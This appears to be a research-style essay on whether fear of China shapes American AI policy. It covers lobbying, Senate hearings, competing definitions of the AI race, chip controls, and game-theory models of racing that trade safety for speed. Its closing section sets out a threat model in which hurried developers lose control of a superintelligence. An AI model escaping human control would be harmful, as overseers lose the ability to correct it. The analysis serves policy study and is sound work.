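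Leading the Future is the most expensive of these efforts. It is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched it in August 2025, and it raised over $100 million. Meta has set up two super PACs of its own. Giving so much money shows that the donors badly want friendly politicians. But those politicians would be worth the money to an AI company even if China had no AI industry, so the spending is poor evidence that the donors fear China.

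### When the story about China changes

Some of the better evidence against the companies is that they ignored facts about China. Sandberg argued in 2019 that Beijing would not break up its technology companies. By April 2021 China had begun to enforce its antitrust law against firms such as Alibaba. Yet in September 2021 CCIA published a white paper warning that American antitrust bills would give foreign companies an advantage. The AI Now Institute calls China's crackdown awkward for people who make this argument. The lobbyists could reply that fines are much milder than a forced break-up. Even so, someone worried mainly about China would probably have addressed the crackdown.

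Zuckerberg in 2018 and the Chamber of Commerce in 2022 made a similar argument about privacy, suggesting that restrictions on the use of personal data would hold American companies back against Chinese ones. AI Now notes that China was developing its own data protection laws in these years. Analysts who studied those laws rejected the idea that Chinese companies could use personal data without regulation, although they did not vouch for how well the state enforced the laws.

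At a Senate hearing in 2023 or 2024, Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia AI, agreed that the government should do something about AI but cautioned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place", because he thought a state-driven approach harmed the public. Some other business leaders opposed strict rules because China regulated too little, whereas Gupta opposed them because it regulated too much. These were different people speaking about different laws, so none of them need have been inconsistent. But if Congress hears that American rules should be light whatever China does, the argument depends little on the facts about China.

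The China argument has not always persuaded the government. In September 2021 twelve former senior defence officials signed a letter repeating the warning that antitrust bills would weaken America against China. *Politico* then found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by large technology companies. Two months before the letter, President Biden had signed an executive order on competition which said that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home, not tolerance of American monopolies. His administration thus rejected the China argument when companies used it against antitrust law, though it went on to design severe chip controls against China. This suggests that his officials did not accept every proposal justified by competition with China.

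### What senators heard

The cases in the table come from critics who were looking for examples. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach 2026) is more systematic. It examines the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, at which twenty-one people gave about fifteen hours of testimony. Leach counts ten witnesses from the technology industry, though in that passage she gives the total as sixteen, not twenty-one. She sorted passages of one to six lines by theme to see which shared ideas about AI kept coming up.

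She found three: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and a set of beliefs she calls "AI nationalism", in which American companies compete with other countries to build a technology that carries American values and interests. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators to weigh security and abuse against preserving the American lead. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthened democracy.

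Leach concludes that senators took up such ideas after industry representatives had laid them out, but her quotations don't show that order. Coons spoke at the first hearing, before Dally testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth, and senators probably knew about the Chinese Communist Party without hearing about it from a chip executive. Leach also set out to find ideas that serve the industry, which made her more likely to find them. She didn't count mentions of China, so we can't tell from her study whether the subject dominated the hearings or came up only occasionally.

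One of her examples suggests that China was not the main obstacle to slowing down. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said he did not expect a pause in AI development. In the passage Leach quotes, he explained that companies were in a "gold rush" with no rules and few law enforcers. Like Ó hÉigeartaigh, he was describing businesses competing for money.

Measuring whether the China argument persuades people would require an experiment. Researchers could show the same proposed AI rule to two randomly chosen groups, add a warning about China for one of them, and compare their support for the rule. A large difference would show that the warning changes how people judge the rule. The experiment would be more informative with congressional staff than with members of the public, who do not write AI laws. Counting how often lobbyists mention China in their filings would also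 help, by showing which policies the argument most often accompanies. Neither method would show whether the people issuing the warning believed it.

### Companies on both sides

The critics' case is least convincing on chip controls. Promoters of the race story keep asking the government to forbid chip sales, which they would not do if the story were simply a sales tool for the technology industry. In an essay for the Hudson Institute, David Feith calls for such a ban, under which American chipmakers would lose customers. He cites estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only about 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026, and argues that this American advantage will last only if policy preserves it.

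The chipmakers have responded with their own race argument. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technologies with the world. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also resisted stronger controls. Anthropic has asked for stronger controls, even though Amazon is one of its main investors. The industry therefore has no single interest for the China argument to serve.

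A critic can answer that each company still favours the version that suits its business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic has Chinese competitors that need them. This is fair for those two companies, but it does not obviously apply to Feith, or to the government specialists who designed the controls in 2022 and had no chips or models to sell. Lu herself writes that some advocates of the race story are no doubt true believers with legitimate concerns.

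Profiting from a warning is weak evidence that the person giving it is insincere. A firm that makes flood barriers will warn people about floods, and its managers may well have gone into the business because they worried about flooding. Among the cases here, Zuckerberg's change of tone between 2016 and 2018 comes closest to showing that a promoter did not believe his own warning. But that change could also be innocent, since he may have hoped to work with China and then given up.

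### The critics' own backers

The critics have funders too, and Lu's article discloses them. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder and also supports the Tarbell Center, where Lu is a resident journalist. Hashim, Transformer's editor, co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down*. The article and the paper should count as one body of evidence because much of the same team produced both.

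A foundation concerned with global catastrophes might want AI development to slow down, which would be easier if fewer people believed in a race with China. That is a reason to suspect the critics, by their own method. But the foundation also backed the research centre where Buchanan and Chhabra had worked, and Lu says so in the article. A writer who was merely serving a donor would be unlikely to mention that.

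## The case that the fear is real but does not settle what to do

On this third view, American leaders sincerely fear losing a race to China, but they define "winning" so loosely that the fear is consistent with almost any policy. Their choice of policy then depends on their interests and their earlier beliefs about AI.

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, told Christopher Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) that both parties want to compete hard with China but that "there's no agreement about what the end state is". Some hawks hope to contain the Communist government until it collapses, as the Soviet one did. Kahl thinks this is infeasible and probably reckless. He wants only to keep the United States secure and prosperous alongside a China that is not going away. The Rhodium Group thinks companies also lack a clear idea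 of what winning would look like.

### Three meanings of the race

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Jim Mitre count five races, including a race to the bottom on safety that both countries should avoid. The meanings of "race" that matter most for the policies discussed here are reaching AGI first, getting the world to use American technology, and putting AI into the armed forces.

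Many of Biden's senior officials came to see the race with China as a race to AGI. To win, an American laboratory would have to build AGI before a Chinese one and keep spies from stealing it. Progress towards AGI has so far depended heavily on computing power, so people who see the race this way count every advanced chip sold to China as a loss. Some of them work outside government, including Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator. He called computing power the "single most important input to winning" at a hearing, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*.

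David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan define winning as market share. In June 2025 Sacks said that if American technology made up 80 percent of the world's computing power in five years, "that means that we won", MeriTalk reported. A month later he said that an 80 percent share for Huawei would mean America had done something very wrong, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025). Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) quotes Krishnan as saying that "the metric is market share."

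On this view, the United States should sell its technology widely. In May 2025, Sacks justified chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia by the need "to win the AI race", according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. In Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025), Krishnan defended limited sales of older chips to China as protecting American firms' market share against Huawei. He also gave the race with China as one reason "we don't want California to set the rules for AI".

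The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, sets out what the race means for the military. In this memo of January 9, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth says he wants American forces to adopt AI and update it "faster than the enemy can adapt". He ordered officials to get the latest models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and to measure how quickly new systems enter use. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system does what people intend. The memo refers to "adversaries" and "the enemy" but never names China, and Hegseth sets no point at which the race ends.

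| | AGI first | Market share | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | Many senior Biden officials | David Sacks, Sriram Krishnan | Pete Hegseth |
| What counts as winning | An American AGI before a Chinese one | About 80 percent of the world on American technology | Fielding new AI faster than an enemy can adapt |
| Chip sales to China | Ban advanced chips | Sell older chips, so that Huawei earns less | Keep chips from China's armed forces |
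| Open-weight models | Keep the best American models closed | Publish good ones to win users abroad | Useful to American forces, but enemies can use them too |
| Safety rules | Affordable if the lead is large | Few, unless customers want them | Accept more risk to gain speed |
| Allies | Share with a trusted circle | Sell to any friendly buyer | Draw on their technology and intelligence |

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run the models. The entries about these models, and the military column's entry about chips, are inferences from each goal, not positions these officials have stated.

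Real policies can mix the meanings. Before leaving office, Biden's administration issued a "diffusion rule" that would have limited chip exports to much of the world. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) describes the rule as a hybrid: Washington would use conditions on chip exports to draw other countries into its camp and shut China out of their markets. Trump's officials rescinded the rule. Sacks complained that it had treated diffusion, the spread of American technology, as "a dirty word".

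### How beliefs and interests fill the gap

People who fear China equally can disagree about chips because they expect different things from AI. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jake Sullivan and a co-author argue that "every confident policy argument rests on hidden assumptions". Those who want to protect the American lead in research assume that breakthroughs will build on one another and be hard to copy, while those who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. Krishnan, who doubts that AGI is near, has reason to care more about customers than about a few months' lead in research.

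Sacks's beliefs seem to come partly from business. He told the June 2025 audience that Washington instinctively tries to restrict and control technology, while Silicon Valley tries to get people to adopt it, and that diffusion "is how technology companies win". When critics accused him of being soft on Beijing, he replied, "I consider myself to be a China hawk", according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025). He may well be sincere, but other self-described China hawks want to ban the sales he defends, so the label is a poor guide to which policy a person will support.

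Even market share does not settle the policy, because it can be measured in different ways. Sacks spoke of computing power in June 2025 and of American companies' market share in July. Krishnan has suggested counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, though Axios thought this would be hard to do, especially for Chinese systems. If the measure is the share of the world's computing power that runs on American technology, an Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre counts towards an American victory, but an official who wants the United States to reach AGI first would see the same chip as help for China.

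Sacks also wanted "a large compute differential between the United States and China", which is a reason to oppose the chip sales that would serve his market-share goal. He and Krishnan can reconcile the two goals by allowing sales of only older chips, but then someone has to decide how old the chips must be. Eric Schmidt, quoted in Phenomenal World, raised a similar problem in 2022 when he asked whether America should cut 15 percent of its technological ties with China or 85 percent. An official can be very afraid of China and still not know how much to cut.

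Other interests can then shape the details. The Trump administration has required chipmakers such as Nvidia to give the government a share of their sales to China. Axios pointed out that this takes money from the companies that are supposed to win the market. A wish for revenue explains the charge better than any of the three meanings.

Sacks's response to Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how someone can interpret news about China to support a policy he already favours. The model, released by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, beat leading American systems in blind tests of coding for websites and apps, and cost roughly 40 percent less. Sacks called this "concerning" and blamed American bans on new data centres and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). At Davos in January, he had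 similarly worried that 1,200 state AI laws could make the United States lose the race (Fortune, 2026). An official trying to reach AGI first could instead have taken Kimi K3 as a reason to tighten chip controls. Anthropic, which also fears a Chinese lead, had proposed five weeks before Sacks's response that the government be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests.

Samm Sacks's remark about attaching the word "China" to a proposal fits this view well, because a proposal can arise for other reasons even if the officials who approve it sincerely fear China.

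### Whether either country can win

Kahl goes further in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), arguing that there may be no overall winner. Like Buchanan, he sees separate contests over the best models, computing power, worldwide adoption, and AI in machines such as robots and weapons, and he thinks different countries could lead in them. He estimates that American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10 percent. But he told Chivvis that China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with some 35,000 in the United States.

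Kahl expects an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American firms sell the most advanced services while Chinese firms spread cheaper technology and put AI into factories. If he is right, officials can nearly always find one contest America is losing and another it is winning, and can cite whichever suits the policy they already prefer. But Kahl does not conclude that America should relax, and he and Mitre want strict export controls as well as narrow cooperation with China on safety.

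In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that the race has no finish line because rivals quickly copy each other's advances. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a competing model four months later. Arbel and Tokson think a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission. They consider one possible exception, an AI system that improves itself too fast for anyone to catch up, but they doubt that progress would keep accelerating that way. Their disagreement with people who want to reach AGI first is therefore mainly about how the technology will develop, and fear of China cannot settle it.

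Späth (2026) argues in *The Great AI Game* that the United States and China really are in a "first-past-the-post" contest, and that only other countries can do well without building the most advanced models. But he also finds that open-source models consistently come close to the best ones within months. If that continues, being first will be worth less than the "first-past-the-post" comparison suggests.

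### What would refute this view

This view would be wrong if leaders who agreed on what winning meant regularly acted against their other interests to do what winning required, and did so because of China. Showing that a policy suited leaders' beliefs about AI is not enough to support the view, because almost any decision reflects some earlier belief. If every such belief counted as a rival explanation to fear of China, the view could never be proved wrong.

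The October 2022 chip controls are the best candidate for a policy that fear of China decided. They cost American companies a great deal, which counts against the strong claim that interests always determine policy. They are weaker evidence against the claim that beliefs about AI determine it. Buchanan's group agreed that computing power was decisive, but a Biden official who thought it mattered little could have feared China just as much and seen no reason to restrict chips.

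Public spending in poor countries would be a similar test of the market-share doctrine. Kahl expects American companies to invest heavily in rich countries and very populous ones, but not in many low-income countries, where they would have too few paying customers. China's government subsidises investment there for political reasons. An administration that cared above all about keeping the world off Chinese technology would pay to compete in those countries, even though its supporters in the industry would earn little from it. Kahl praises Trump's order to bundle American AI products for export, but he wants the administration to fund it fully and invest in places such as Nigeria.

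Hegseth's memo provides a possible test of the military meaning. He wants the newest models quickly, but he wants every contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use". If the company with the best model refused that clause, he would have to choose between speed and his objection to limits set by suppliers. If he took the model anyway, that would suggest the race mattered more to him.

Congress provides a partial counterexample. After Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress review and block such sales. Reuters reported that he scheduled a vote despite White House pushback. The committee approved the bill in January 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). Defying a president of one's own party is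 risky, so the vote is some evidence that fear of China can outweigh party loyalty. But the bill would give Mast's own committee, among others, the power to review chip licences, so the committee's members also had an institutional reason to support it.

### Is vagueness normal?

One objection is that strategies usually have vague goals. Kahl himself calls competition "more verb than outcome", and Chivvis thinks the word suits relations with China because neither country is about to disappear. American presidents opposed the Soviet Union for forty years without agreeing on how the Cold War would end. A vague goal helps hold a coalition together and leaves room to adjust as AI develops. On this account, Sacks and the advocates of chip bans are allies who disagree about tactics.

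That is a fair defence of having no finish line, but it works only if people with different goals can agree on what to do next. A Cold War official who hoped for Soviet collapse and one who hoped for stable coexistence could both support NATO. Officials who want to reach AGI first and officials who want market share can both cite fear of China to justify their positions, but they disagree about whether to approve the same shipment of chips.

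Sullivan and his co-author accept that nobody knows how AI will develop, and want policies that would work in several possible futures, but they still think strategy should begin with "a clear definition of success". A government could follow their advice without predicting when AGI will arrive, for example by saying in advance what evidence would make it sell more or fewer chips. If officials did this and kept to it, they would give much better evidence that China was driving their decisions.

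## What race models predict when rivals are unsure of each other

A government that promised to change its AI policy in response to evidence about China would first have to decide which evidence matters. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its models of races can help with that decision by showing what a leader would have to believe and want for racing to be the best choice.

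### A race in four numbers

Suppose the United States and China each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race to build powerful AI or to hold back. The table gives the value of each outcome to the United States on an invented scale. China's values are the mirror image.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| The United States races | 3 | 2 |

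The best outcome, with a payoff of 4, is for both countries to hold back, because they avoid the expense and danger of hurrying. The worst, with a payoff of 0, is to hold back while China races. Racing has a payoff of 3 if China holds back and 2 if China races too. If q is the chance that China races, the average payoff is 4 × (1 − q), or 4 − 4q, for holding back and 3 × (1 − q) + 2q, or 3 − q, for racing. Racing is therefore better when q is greater than one third.

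Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. A president with these values would prefer that nobody raced, but he races if he thinks there is a 40 percent chance that China will. If his estimate falls to 30 percent, he stops, so fear of China helps drive his decision. Einstein seems to have thought about the atomic bomb this way. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, quote him as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

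In a prisoner's dilemma, the president's estimate makes no difference to his choice. If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other numbers stay the same, racing is worth 5 − 3q, which is more than 4 − 4q whatever q is. This president would race even if he were certain that China would hold back, because he wants to be alone in front, so his motive is more ambition than fear.

The two games help explain why a policy might not respond to news. If news about China's plans never changes a leader's policy, he either sees a prisoner's dilemma or has another motive, such as economic growth or the support of the AI industry. But even in the stag hunt, news should change his policy only if it moves his estimate of the chance that China will race across the one-third threshold. A president who lowers his estimate from 90 to 50 percent should keep racing.

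### Trading safety for speed

A model in which countries only choose whether to race leaves out how recklessly they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes that the main choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

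The winner's AI then either succeeds or causes a disaster that hurts everyone. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the chance of success is 70 percent and the chance of disaster is 30 percent. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its enmity. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

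The model is easiest to solve with two teams that know each other's capabilities. Here, s is the leader's safety level, d is its lead in capability, and e is the enmity between the teams.

1. The pursuer can overtake only by choosing a safety level slightly below s − d. It then wins, and succeeds with a probability of about s − d.
2. If the pursuer lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s on average.
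3. The pursuer therefore stays behind as long as s − d is no greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s being no greater than d/e.
4. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses d/e, or 1 if d/e is more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the race ends in disaster four times out of five. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. The pursuer would then get just under 0.3 by overtaking and (1 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.3 by staying behind, so it has no reason to overtake.

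The paper does not mention that this game can have other equilibria, meaning other pairs of choices that neither team would want to change alone. Suppose enmity (e) is 0.4, the lead (d) is 0.2, and the leader wins ties. If the pursuer picks a safety level of 0.1, the leader can go no higher than 0.3 without losing the race. The pursuer gets 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 by staying behind and less than 0.1 by overtaking, so it has no reason to change its choice either. By the same reasoning, any leader safety level between d and d/e (capped at 1) gives an equilibrium. With the same enmity and the same lead, the chance of disaster could therefore be as low as 50 percent or as high as 80 percent, depending on how reckless each team expects the other to be.

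Emery-Xu and colleagues partly remove this ambiguity by adding luck to the race, so that the team with the higher score usually wins but not always. They prove that there is then only one equilibrium, and that the leader's safety in it approaches d/e as the amount of luck shrinks towards zero. This limit is the safest of the possible results, and the one Armstrong and colleagues had found.

Only the pursuer's enmity matters in the four steps above. If the United States leads and luck plays no part, its safety depends on how much Chinese leaders would hate an American success, and American fear of China has no effect. American enmity would matter if the United States were behind, or if it did not know how capable China was. An American government that wants room to be more cautious could therefore try to make an American victory less frightening to Beijing.

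### When the nearest pursuer is at home

*Racing to the Precipice* gives every team the same enmity and leaves unequal enmities for later work. The following example, which is not from the paper, extends the model with invented numbers. An American company leads, with one American and one Chinese company behind it. Each pursuer limits the leader's safety to the lead over that pursuer divided by that pursuer's enmity, and the leader has to stay within the lower limit.

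| | Lead over American pursuer | Its enmity | Limit | Lead over Chinese pursuer | Its enmity | Limit | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild domestic rivalry | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bitter domestic rivalry | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In the first row, China drives the leader's risk-taking, but only weakly. Without the Chinese company, the leader's safety would rise only from 0.2 to 0.25. In the second row, removing the Chinese company would change nothing, because the American pursuer already holds the leader's safety down to 0.1. The leader's chief executive there might sincerely and rightly fear China, but would take the same risks without a Chinese competitor.

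Knowing which row describes the real industry requires knowing how large the leads are and how much each company would mind losing to each of the others. A domestic rival that is close behind does not drive a company's choices unless the company would also mind losing to that rival.

### Is it safer to know less?

Armstrong and colleagues compare three settings. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this resembled AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In the second, each team knows only its own capability, and in the third, every team knows every team's capability.

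In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, M. When M is large, capability matters more and a team gains relatively little by cutting corners. The table gives the paper's formulas for two teams, with safety capped at 1, and the chance of disaster they imply for three pairs of values.

| What teams know | Safety level | M = 1, enmity 1 | M = 1, enmity 0.5 | M = 2, enmity 1 |
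|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | M / (2 × enmity) | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | Own capability / (1 + enmity) | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | Leader's lead / enmity | 67% | 42% | 42% |

In every column, the race is safest when teams know nothing about either side's capability. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know both capabilities or only their own depends on the level of enmity and how much capability matters. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only against another weak team. When both capabilities are known, the danger comes from close races, which can occur even between two strong teams. Close races are the bigger problem if capability matters a lot. In the middle column, where enmity is low and capability matters less, the race is more dangerous when each team knows only its own capability.

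Emery-Xu and colleagues find that whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities or keep them secret depends on how much luck affects the race. They use "decisiveness" to mean how reliably a small advantage in performance wins. When decisiveness is high, secrecy is safer, because two states that discover they are close cut safety sharply to gain the little extra speed that decides the race. When it is low, cutting corners helps much less, and both become more careful. Knowing the rival's capability is then safer, since a weak state that knows it is far behind has little reason to take risks. In their main simulation, the switch happens when decisiveness is about 6, on a scale where 0 means that the result is pure luck, though that number has no direct counterpart in the real world.

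Race models suggest that leaders who expect fast, predictable progress probably also think a race is decisive. If so, the AI specialists in government who trust scaling laws and expect AGI soon are the most likely to give up safety when they learn of a close Chinese rival. An official who thinks breakthroughs are largely luck would have less reason to do so, even if he feared China just as much.

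The results so far assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but real competitors test dangerous systems along the way. When the loser's tests also carry risk, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both sides choose less safety, because each now gets only part of the benefit of its own care. They also find that when one state minds disasters less than its rival does, the rival becomes less careful too. An American official who believes that Beijing is careless about AI accidents could therefore use the model to defend weaker safety measures at home, but that defence depends on the belief being correct.

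### The missile race as a case

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* presents one historical case for each combination of a large or small gap between rivals and public or secret capabilities. The case most relevant to fear of China is the race for long-range missiles in the late 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

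For Emery-Xu and colleagues, the American missile build-up shows what happens when a state wrongly believes that it is behind and cannot check. The United States discovered its mistake in 1961 and still had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. If fear of a Soviet lead had been the only driver, the correction should have slowed the programme. American leaders may have wanted superiority whatever the Soviet Union had, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or other interests may have taken over. They may also have expected the Soviet Union to catch up, in which case the number of missiles it had in 1961 mattered less than the number they expected it to build.

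The missile race fits the model imperfectly, because the model is about inventing a dangerous technology, and by the 1960s the race was mostly about making more copies of one that already existed. The satellite race is closer. President Eisenhower had given little priority to the speed of the American programme before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. He then changed course, and the first American satellite went up four months later. In this case, public evidence that a rival was slightly ahead sped up the American programme. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because there is only one example for each combination.

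### How a small suspicion can spread

Rivals can also be unsure what the other side wants. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, studied two countries that each decide whether to build a new weapon. Most leaders in the model would rather that nobody armed. Arming means giving up something else, such as schools the leader could have built. Leaders differ in how much this loss matters to them, and neither knows how much it matters to the other. For a few leaders it matters so little that they arm whatever the rival does.

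These committed leaders can be very rare and still cause an arms race. Suppose arming costs between 0 and 1 with every cost equally likely, arming alone brings a gain of 0.01, and staying unarmed while the rival arms brings a loss of 2. These numbers are invented, but they satisfy the paper's assumptions. A leader arms if his cost is below

0.01 × (chance that the rival holds back) + 2 × (chance that the rival arms).

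Only the 1 percent of leaders with a cost below 0.01 arm whatever their rival does. But once everyone knows that at least 1 percent will arm, leaders with costs up to about 0.03 want to arm too. With 3 percent now expected to arm, leaders with costs up to about 0.07 also want to, and the share grows to roughly 15, 31 and 62 percent before it reaches everyone. A race is then certain, although 99 percent of leaders would have preferred that neither side armed.

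The suspicion spreads this far only if there are enough leaders at each cost of arming to frighten those whose cost is slightly higher. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. For every possible cost, the share of leaders with that cost or less, multiplied by the loss from being caught unarmed, must be at least as large as the cost. In the example, the share equals the cost and the loss is 2, so the condition holds. If nearly all leaders found arming expensive and few were in between, the spread could stop early. It also stops if both sides know what one of them wants, because each side must be unsure of the other for suspicion to keep spreading.

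Talk can prevent the race even though no court enforces promises between great powers. This is surprising because every leader, peaceful or not, would like the other side to disarm and so has a reason to sound friendly. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, leaders of intermediate toughness talk like hawks. These leaders care most about doing the same as their rival, and open hostility lets them predict what the rival will do. If both leaders talk like hawks, they recognise that neither is fully committed to arming and both hold back, but if only one does, both arm. The most aggressive leaders pretend to be doves so that they can arm against a trusting rival.

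After both leaders send dovish messages, a peaceful leader knows that his rival is either also peaceful or a committed aggressor. Ruling out the types in between keeps suspicion from building on itself, so peaceful leaders can risk not arming. If committed aggressors are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero. The model also has equilibria in which each side ignores what the other says, so talk helps only if leaders expect messages to be informative.

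Baliga and Sjöström match these strategies to cases. In 1935 Hitler signed a naval agreement with Britain that he did not intend to keep, which makes him an aggressor posing as a dove. Baliga and Sjöström think the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963. President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later made successful arms control agreements with it. The talks between Trump and Xi in 2026 could serve the same purpose, but a peaceful leader and a committed racer would both offer friendly words at a summit. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk is useless because each side would race even if it believed the other's promise not to.

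### A rival that is slightly behind

In the models so far, each side makes a single decision about arming or safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), lets rivals wait. Two states gradually learn more about a technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Waiting makes the technology safer but gives the rival a chance to win first.

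The draft finds that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up, but one that is slightly behind, hates the idea of losing and has a usable technology may gamble on deploying it too early. The leader may then take more risks too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, which reduces the danger. When enmity is only moderate, a close race is more dangerous, as is usually assumed.

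This conflicts with the formula from *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a larger lead always allows more safety until the leader is completely safe. In that 2013 model, a laggard can compete only by being reckless, whereas the later model includes time, so a laggard can also compete by learning. The two models therefore have opposite policy implications if China is capable, hostile and slightly behind. In the 2013 model, chip controls that widen the gap let the United States be more careful. In the later model, the same controls might keep China where it is most tempted to gamble, unless they push it so far back that it gives up.

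Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one of their simulations with fairly low enmity, neither state deploys while one is behind if the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If research lowers that chance below about 17 percent, both states deploy at every stage, and the overall danger of the race rises. Reducing the chance further makes the race safer. This result depends on choosing the least dangerous equilibrium where the model has several, so real rivals might do worse.

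### Where the models disagree about information

| Model | What rivals may not know | Effect of knowing more |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Capabilities, including their own | Ignorance is safest; knowing the rival's capability is often worst when enmity is high |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Capabilities, in a race with some luck | Knowing the rival's capability is safer than secrecy unless small advantages are decisive |
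| Baliga and Sjöström | How willing the rival is to arm | Talk can almost remove the danger if committed aggressors are rare |
| Stafford and colleagues | Nothing about each other's current knowledge | They do not compare secrecy with openness, but expect openness to help close rivals and to turn some hopeless laggards into dangerous ones |

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because "information" covers three different things. Learning how capable a rival is can start a sprint, while learning that the rival does not want to race can prevent one. Learning how its technology works, for instance by stealing it, changes who is ahead. A single spy might obtain all three kinds of information, and their effects could conflict.

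Armstrong and colleagues disagree with Emery-Xu and colleagues about whether rivals are safer knowing how close a race is. Suppose American intelligence finds that a Chinese laboratory is only a few months behind. If small leads decide the race, both sides would be safer if neither knew how close it was. If luck matters more, openness is better, partly because competitors with no hope of winning would learn this and stop. Nobody has measured how much small leads matter relative to luck in AI races, so neither model can settle whether to publish the finding.

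*The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. No outside authority has to enforce the pact if both sides gain by keeping it. But when technological leadership is very valuable, the pact can work only for some sizes of the gap between the leader and the laggard.

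### The argument that racing defeats itself

Some critics accept that superintelligence would bring great power and that China might seek it, but still think racing is a mistake. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is irrational even on its own terms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum made a related case in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), and later developed it with Rendall for a potential contest between the United States and China.

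Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers. The first is that the United States might lose, since at most one country can win. The second is war. If both governments believe that the first to reach superintelligence will dominate, the one falling behind has a reason to attack before its rival gets there. AI capability is also much harder to assess than planes or missiles, so both governments might enter a crisis expecting to win. The third is that hurried developers lose control of a superintelligence, in which case neither country dominates.

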